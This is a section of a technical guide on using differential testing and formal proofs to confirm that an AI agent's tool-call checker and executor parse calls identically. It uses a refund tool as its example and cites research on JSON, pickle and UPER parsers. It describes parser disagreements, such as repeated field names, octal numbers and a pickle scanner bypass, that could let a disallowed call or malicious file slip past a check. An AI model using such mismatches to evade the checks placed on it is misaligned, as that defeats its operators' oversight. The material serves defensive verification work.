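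## Testing and proving that two readings agree

With a canonical form, a team only has to check that the executor parses the gateway's output into the call that the checker approved. The team can test this by running both programs on many inputs, or it can prove it. Testing works even when another company owns the executor and keeps its source code private. A proof also covers untested inputs, but it requires the source code, and the deployed version has to match that code.

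### How to run a differential test

*Differential testing* gives the same input to several programs and compares their results. William McKeeman described the method in 1998. It suits formats without a precise standard, because the tester only needs to know whether the programs agree. Researchers later applied it to security software. Frankencerts, from 2014, recombined parts of real website certificates and compared which of the new certificates different libraries accepted. T-Reqs, from 2021, generated web requests from a grammar, mutated them and looked for servers that parsed the same request differently.

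For an agent's tool calls, the procedure is:

1. **List every parser on the path**, with its version and settings. The witnesses described earlier can reveal hops that the documentation leaves out. Settings matter because one library can return different values with coercion on and off.
2. **Generate inputs from a grammar, then mutate them.** Useful mutations repeat a name, change its capitals, add an escape, cut the text short or move a number to the edge of its range.
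3. **Run each component's real code**, in the deployed version, with a recorder in place of the payment step. A substitute parser may lack the quirk that causes the trouble.
4. **Record each reading with its types**, so that the whole number 10, the decimal 10.0 and the text "10" all look different.
5. **Separate disagreements from rejections**, and record which component rejected the input.

The type labels prevent a mistake in the test itself. Python treats 10 and 10.0 as equal, and also 1 and `True`, so a test that compares readings with Python's ordinary equality would miss those differences. Here are four possible results for one checker and one executor:

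| Amount in the input | Checker's reading | Executor's reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10` | Whole number 10 | Whole number 10 | Agreement |
| `10`, then `1000` under the same name | Whole number 10 | Whole number 1,000 | Disagreement |
| `10.0` | Decimal 10.0 | Rejects | A legitimate refund may fail |
| `0144` | Rejects | Whole number 144 | Safe only if the checker's error blocks the call |

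Comparing readings is harder when the parsers are written in different programming languages. Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, had each of 22 parsers write its reading back out as JSON. In 24 hours, the researchers found 29,266 inputs for which the results differed in meaning. The parsers agreed completely only within two groups, one of eight parsers and the other consisting of the Chrome and Firefox parsers. Google's Gson library dropped every field whose value was null, which could cause a later program to fill in a default value.

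With this method, a fault in the code that writes the JSON looks like a parsing fault. The researchers also passed the outputs through another JSON parser to remove differences in spelling. If that parser drops repeated names, it could hide a disagreement about them. A team with only two or three components can avoid both problems by writing a small function for each component that prints every field with its type.

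### Scanners and loaders for pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many developers use it to share machine-learning models. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object, so a malicious file can run commands when someone loads it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face therefore scan these files. The scanner corresponds to a policy checker and the loader to an executor. Applegate and Kellas (2026) report in *PICKLEFUZZER* that all the public scanners they know of parse files with Python's `pickletools` module, while loading uses one of two other modules.

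Applegate and Kellas tested the three modules from Python 3.13.0 against one another. Pickle has no official specification, so they worked out a grammar from the modules' code. Their program generated files of up to 20 instructions and varied the loaders' settings, including the text encoding. They patched the loaders to reveal their internal storage and replaced imported functions with harmless stand-ins. They then compared whether each module raised an error and what each of the two loaders had stored.

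A week of testing produced over 42 million inputs on which some modules raised an error and others did not, and about 1,500 on which the loaders stored different data. These came from only 13 distinct discrepancies, all found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. Inputs of five or fewer instructions were enough to expose all 14.

Four of the 14 mismatches could let a malicious file past a scanner. In one, the loaders accepted hexadecimal numbers, but `pickletools` accepted only decimal and raised an error. The scanner printed the error and then reported no infected files. Python's developers have fixed this mismatch. A scanner can also guard against unknown mismatches by treating any file it can't parse as unsafe.

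A researcher who spent 60 hours looking for discrepancies by hand also found 14. The program had found ten of the same ones, so the two searches found 18 in total. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method gives 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20 discrepancies, which would leave about two unfound. The true number is probably higher, because the method is accurate only if every discrepancy is equally easy to find. Two of the four that the program missed needed very large numbers, and the other two needed an exact relationship between an instruction's argument and the size of the file.

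### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a test finds no disagreement in *n* independent random inputs. If disagreements occur at a rate *p* among the inputs that the generator produces, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
>
> *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

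For *n* = 10,000 inputs with no disagreements, the bound is about 0.0003, or three disagreements in every 10,000 inputs. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no disagreements in a test this long would be less than 5%. An agent service that handles a million similar calls a day could still have up to 300 disagreements a day.

Yang and colleagues recorded 4,012 Linux shell calls, all of which arrived intact. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.075%, or one call in 1,300. This bound is optimistic because the calls came from only nine developers, and calls by the same person tend to be similar.

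Reducing the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Even then, it would be a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, because *p* is the rate of disagreement among the generator's inputs and an attacker doesn't use the generator. Suppose two parsers disagree about a single 64-bit order number. Ten thousand random order numbers have about a 5 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of including it, but someone who has read the code can send it on the first attempt. And if the generator never repeats a field name, no number of tests will find a disagreement about repeated names.

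The pickle tests show the same problem. After the first six minutes, the generator ran for almost a week without finding anything new, although at least one discrepancy remained. Raising the size limits exposed it within ten minutes.

Many testing tools also break the assumption of independence because they are *coverage-guided*, meaning they favour inputs similar to earlier ones that reached new parts of the code. This usually finds more bugs, but the 3/*n* formula no longer applies.

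A reviewer judging a test meant to stop attackers should look at which rules its input generator can break. The team can find out by planting known faults. They can make one copy of the executor that keeps the first of two repeated names, another that ignores capitalization, and so on, then see whether the test catches each one.

### What a verified parser guarantees

A *verified parser* comes with a computer-checked proof about how it maps text to values. The word can refer to several different properties. Let *p* be the parser and *s* the serializer, the code that writes a value out as text:

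| Property | Statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | If *p*(*b*) = *a*, the grammar allows *b* as a way to write *a* | Accepting a malformed refund or misreading its amount |
| Completeness | If the grammar allows *b* as a way to write *a*, then *p*(*b*) = *a* | Rejecting a legitimate refund |
| Round trip | *p*(*s*(*a*)) = *a* for every *a* | Writing 10 and reading it back as 100 |
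| One encoding per value | If *p*(*b*) = *a*, then *s*(*a*) = *b* | Accepting two spellings of the same refund |

*Meta-F\** (2018), a paper on automating proofs in the verification language F\*, states the last two together: serializing a value and then parsing the result returns the original value, and parsing bytes and then serializing the result returns the original bytes. Researchers call a format with one encoding per value *non-malleable*.

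Soundness guarantees agreement if the grammar gives each text at most one value. Suppose the checker reads *b* as *a* and the executor reads it as *a′*. If both parsers are sound for the same grammar, *b* is a way to write both *a* and *a′*, so *a* = *a′*, as the agreement condition requires. If both parsers are also complete, neither will reject a valid call, which keeps legitimate refunds from failing.

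EverParse generates verified parsers in C from a description of a format. According to its developers' slides at LangSec, the generated code accepts every valid message, rejects every malformed one and stays within its memory. It also never fetches the same data twice, so another program can't change a value between the check and the use. Verified parsers can be fast enough for heavy use. Slides for the IETF, an internet standards body, report that EverParse code validates every network packet that passes through the virtual switch in Microsoft's Hyper-V, which is part of Windows and the Azure cloud.

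*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) extends EverParse to CBOR, a binary format with a data model similar to JSON's. It provides verified parsers and serializers in C and Rust for formats that the researchers proved non-malleable. A team that controls both the gateway and the executor could use this code with CBOR instead of JSON for the last hop.

### Testing other parsers against a verified one

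Comparing ordinary parsers with each other can't reveal a mistake they all share. To find such mistakes, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VUPER*, built a verified parser for UPER, a compact format for messages between phones, cell towers and vehicles, and used it as the reference. They tested 11 implementations, seven open-source and four commercial, and found 20 types of inconsistency with the standard, four of which occurred in every implementation.

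Some inconsistencies came from missing range checks. A number from 1 to 6 takes three bits, which can also represent two values outside that range, and some parsers accepted those values. Other inconsistencies arose when a parser lost track of where the next field started. One parser ignored a marker for additional fields and read their bits as the next field, which could make a phone use the wrong encryption key.

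The researchers also compared their method with two alternatives on 14 of the 20 types of fault. Testing with more than 10,000 deliberately invalid messages revealed two of the 14, and comparing five ordinary parsers with one another revealed five. These low scores are more informative than the verified parser's score of 14, because the list consists of faults that the verified parser had already found.

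If a policy checker and an executor make the same parsing mistake, their readings may stop agreeing when someone replaces either component. Comparing them with a verified reference can reveal the shared mistake before that happens, and also shows which parser is wrong when two disagree.

Strict parsing had a drawback here too. The verified parser rejected 3,906 of 18,499 real 5G messages from one network operator, or 21%, while the other parsers accepted all of them. The rejected messages included default values that senders should omit under the standard. A network that switched to this parser without fixing the sender would lose those messages.

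Format updates were another difficulty. An older parser has to skip fields that a newer version adds, so a value no longer has only one encoding. For these messages, Zhou and colleagues proved a weaker property: the serializer can still write out whatever the parser returns. Their parser also reports when it finds unknown fields, and a policy checker could use this to deny a call that has fields outside its schema.

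The proof's trusted base includes the proof assistant, the step that converts the proved code to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. The researchers also had to interpret a standard written in English. To help check their interpretation, they ran tests against ordinary parsers, and the results agreed on over 99% of generated inputs.

### Verified parsers for JSON

Several JSON parsers have proofs, but the proofs cover different things:

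- *fstar json parser*, written in F*, is sound and complete for the JSON grammar. It accepts a string exactly when the string is valid JSON, and returns a matching parse tree.
- The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Json_Parser* uses a verified parser generator. Its grammar begins with ready-made tokens, such as "a string" or "a number", so it does not specify how characters become those tokens.
- coreJSON, a C library for small devices from FreeRTOS, has a proof of safe memory use. Such a proof rules out crashes and corruption, but the parser could satisfy it and still return the wrong amount.

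Even the strongest of these guarantees leaves out some differences that matter for tool calls. A complete parser has to accept repeated names, and its theorem doesn't cover the later steps of choosing which amount to keep, converting it to a double, filling in default values or coercing types. For the refund tool, a useful theorem would cover everything from the bytes to the typed call, using a grammar that lists each field once.

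*CBCL* (2026) presents a message language for agents, with a parser proved in Lean to be sound and complete for the whole message grammar. According to the paper, this rules out a differential between the specification and the implementation. The proof does not cover other programs that parse the same message with different code.

### How Cedar tests its production code

Disselkoen and colleagues compared Cedar's Lean model with its Rust engine by running random policies, data and requests through both every day, for six hours per test. By 2026, Amazon was running about 100 million of these comparisons a night, according to Pant's *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (2026).

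The generator has to produce related inputs, because a random request is rarely relevant to a random policy. Cedar's generator starts with a schema, creates data that fits it, then writes policies and requests that refer to the data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in one generator's policies were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

By 2024, testing had found 21 bugs and attempts at proofs had found four more. Ten of the 21 were differences between the model and the Rust code. For example, the two measured string length differently, and Amazon dropped that feature before release. The Rust code also accepted octal numbers in IP addresses, while the model did not, which is the same kind of difference as reading `0144` as 100 rather than 144.

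The Lean model covers the evaluator, which works out whether each policy applies; the authorizer, which combines the results; and the validator, which checks policies for type errors. It does not cover the parsers for policy text and JSON schemas. The print-and-parse test mentioned earlier prints a policy, parses the text, and checks whether the result matches the original policy, so it only tests the parser on text that the printer can write.

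As a result, the tests missed a crash on malformed input and some malformed policies that the parser wrongly accepted. A separate test with random bytes found nothing, probably because random bytes seldom look enough like a policy to get far into the parser. The tests needed almost-valid policies, which is why the procedure above mutates the output of a grammar. Similarly, the JSON schema parser accepted unknown attributes, and the tests missed this because they included no malformed schemas.

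Printing a parsed call and parsing it again gives good evidence that the two readings agree if the gateway writes every call itself, since the executor then receives only text that the gateway can produce. The evidence is weak when the system forwards the model's original text.

Amazon has also verified production code directly, without a separate model. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes an engine that the company wrote in Dafny and deployed in 2024 for its cloud services, which call it a billion times a second. This approach removes the risk that a model and the engine behave differently, but the project took four years.

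### Proving the round trip for a refund

For a small format, the round-trip proof is short. Suppose the gateway writes each refund like this, with no spaces:

```
{"order_id":"A17","amount":10}
```

The order number is always a capital letter and two digits, and the amount is a whole number. The executor's parser matches the fixed text, takes three characters as the order number, and reads digits up to the closing brace. The fixed text and the order number come back unchanged, so the remaining task is to show that the amount does too.

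Let digits(*n*) be the text for *n*, and value(*t*) the number that the parser reads from text *t*. A single digit is read correctly. For a larger number, the gateway writes digits(⌊*n*/10⌋) followed by the last digit, *n* mod 10. When the parser reaches a new digit, it multiplies the number so far by ten and adds the digit:

> value(digits(*n*)) = 10 × value(digits(⌊*n*/10⌋)) + (*n* mod 10)
>
> = 10 × ⌊*n*/10⌋ + (*n* mod 10)
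>
> = *n*

The middle step uses the same claim for the smaller number ⌊*n*/10⌋, so the claim holds for every *n* by induction.

Free text is harder because it may contain the characters that mark its end. *CBCL* has a general round-trip theorem only for symbols that are not empty, contain no delimiters and don't look like a number or a true-or-false value. A symbol spelled `10` would come back as a number. A refund note would need a rule for escaping quotation marks and backslashes, and a proof that the parser reverses the escaping.

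If the executor's code isn't available for a proof, the team may be able to test every call the checker can approve. With 26 letters, 100 pairs of digits and whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $100, the checker can allow only 260,000 refunds. The team can write each in canonical form and run it through the executor's parser. If all come back unchanged, the round-trip condition holds for that version of the executor, as long as its reading depends only on the bytes. The 3/*n* bound isn't needed because every input has been tested.

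### Joining the parser and the policy

The round-trip lemma can now extend the policy theorem to the call that runs. As before, *w* is the gateway's writer, *e* the executor's reading and *P* the set of permitted calls:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The executor received bytes *c* and ran call *x* | Starting assumption |
| 2 | *e*(*c*) = *x* | Definition of *e* |
| 3 | *c* = *w*(*a*), for some call *a* that the checker allowed | Only the gateway can reach the executor, and nothing changes its bytes |
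| 4 | *a* is in *P* | Policy theorem |
| 5 | *e*(*w*(*a*)) = *a* or ⊥ | Round-trip lemma |
| 6 | *x* = *a* | Lines 2, 3 and 5, because *x* is a call and not ⊥ |
| 7 | *x* is in *P* | Lines 4 and 6 |

A computer can check the policy theorem, the round-trip lemma and the logic that joins them. Line 2 also depends on the running executor matching the *e* in the proof, and on the tool acting on the values it parsed. Line 3 depends on network rules, credentials and the code that connects the gateway to the executor. All of these dependencies remain in the trusted base, along with the proof checker, the compilers, the operating system, the hardware and the assumption that *P* matches what the shop's owner wants.

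The web-request gate built by Iammongkol and colleagues shows how such a chain looks in practice. The gate copies the policy, the request and the user's session data into a 75-byte buffer, and a parser generated by EverParse accepts or rejects the buffer. Their argument has two parts:

1. For every possible buffer, the parser accepts exactly when the bytes satisfy a list of constraints. A computer checked this part.
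2. For a buffer built from a particular policy, request and session, those constraints are equivalent to the policy's decision rule. The researchers proved this part by hand.

Together, the two parts of the argument show that the parser accepts exactly the requests that the policy allows. The code that copies the values into the buffer is unproved. It makes only fixed copies, with no branches or calculations, and the researchers rely on inspection and 46 tests to check it. If it put a value in the wrong position, both parts of the argument would still be true, but the gate could make the wrong decision.

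The deployed gate also destroys the original web request after extracting the fields it needs, so the application can't parse the request's address again. The application still receives the request's body, however. If the body contained a tool call, another parser would have to read it, and the chain would need another round-trip lemma.

### Questions for a system said to be verified

A reviewer can use the following questions to find out how much of this chain a system has:

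| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem start from bytes or from a parsed call? | The theorem's full statement, and the code that supplies its inputs |
| Which property of the parser did the developers prove? | Separate theorems for memory safety, soundness, completeness, round trip and one encoding per value |
| Does the grammar settle the value as well as the syntax? | Expected readings for repeated names, large numbers, nulls, missing fields and escapes |
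| Is the proved code the code that runs? | A reproducible build from the proved source, or recent test results against the model |
| Which other components parse the call? | A list with versions and settings, confirmed by a recording at each hop |
| What does the executor receive? | The bytes captured at the executor, next to the call that the checker approved |
| What did the tests compare? | Saved readings with their types, including which component rejected each input |
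| Which inputs could the tests not produce? | The grammar, the mutations and the size limits, plus results on planted faults |
| What happens when the checker fails? | Test calls that cause a parsing error, a crash and a timeout, with proof that nothing ran |
| Can anything reach the executor without the checker? | Failed attempts to call it directly, and a list of who holds its credentials |
| What happens after an update? | A release process that repeats the tests and proofs when either component changes |
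| What remains in the trusted base? | A list of its parts, with an owner and the supporting evidence for each |
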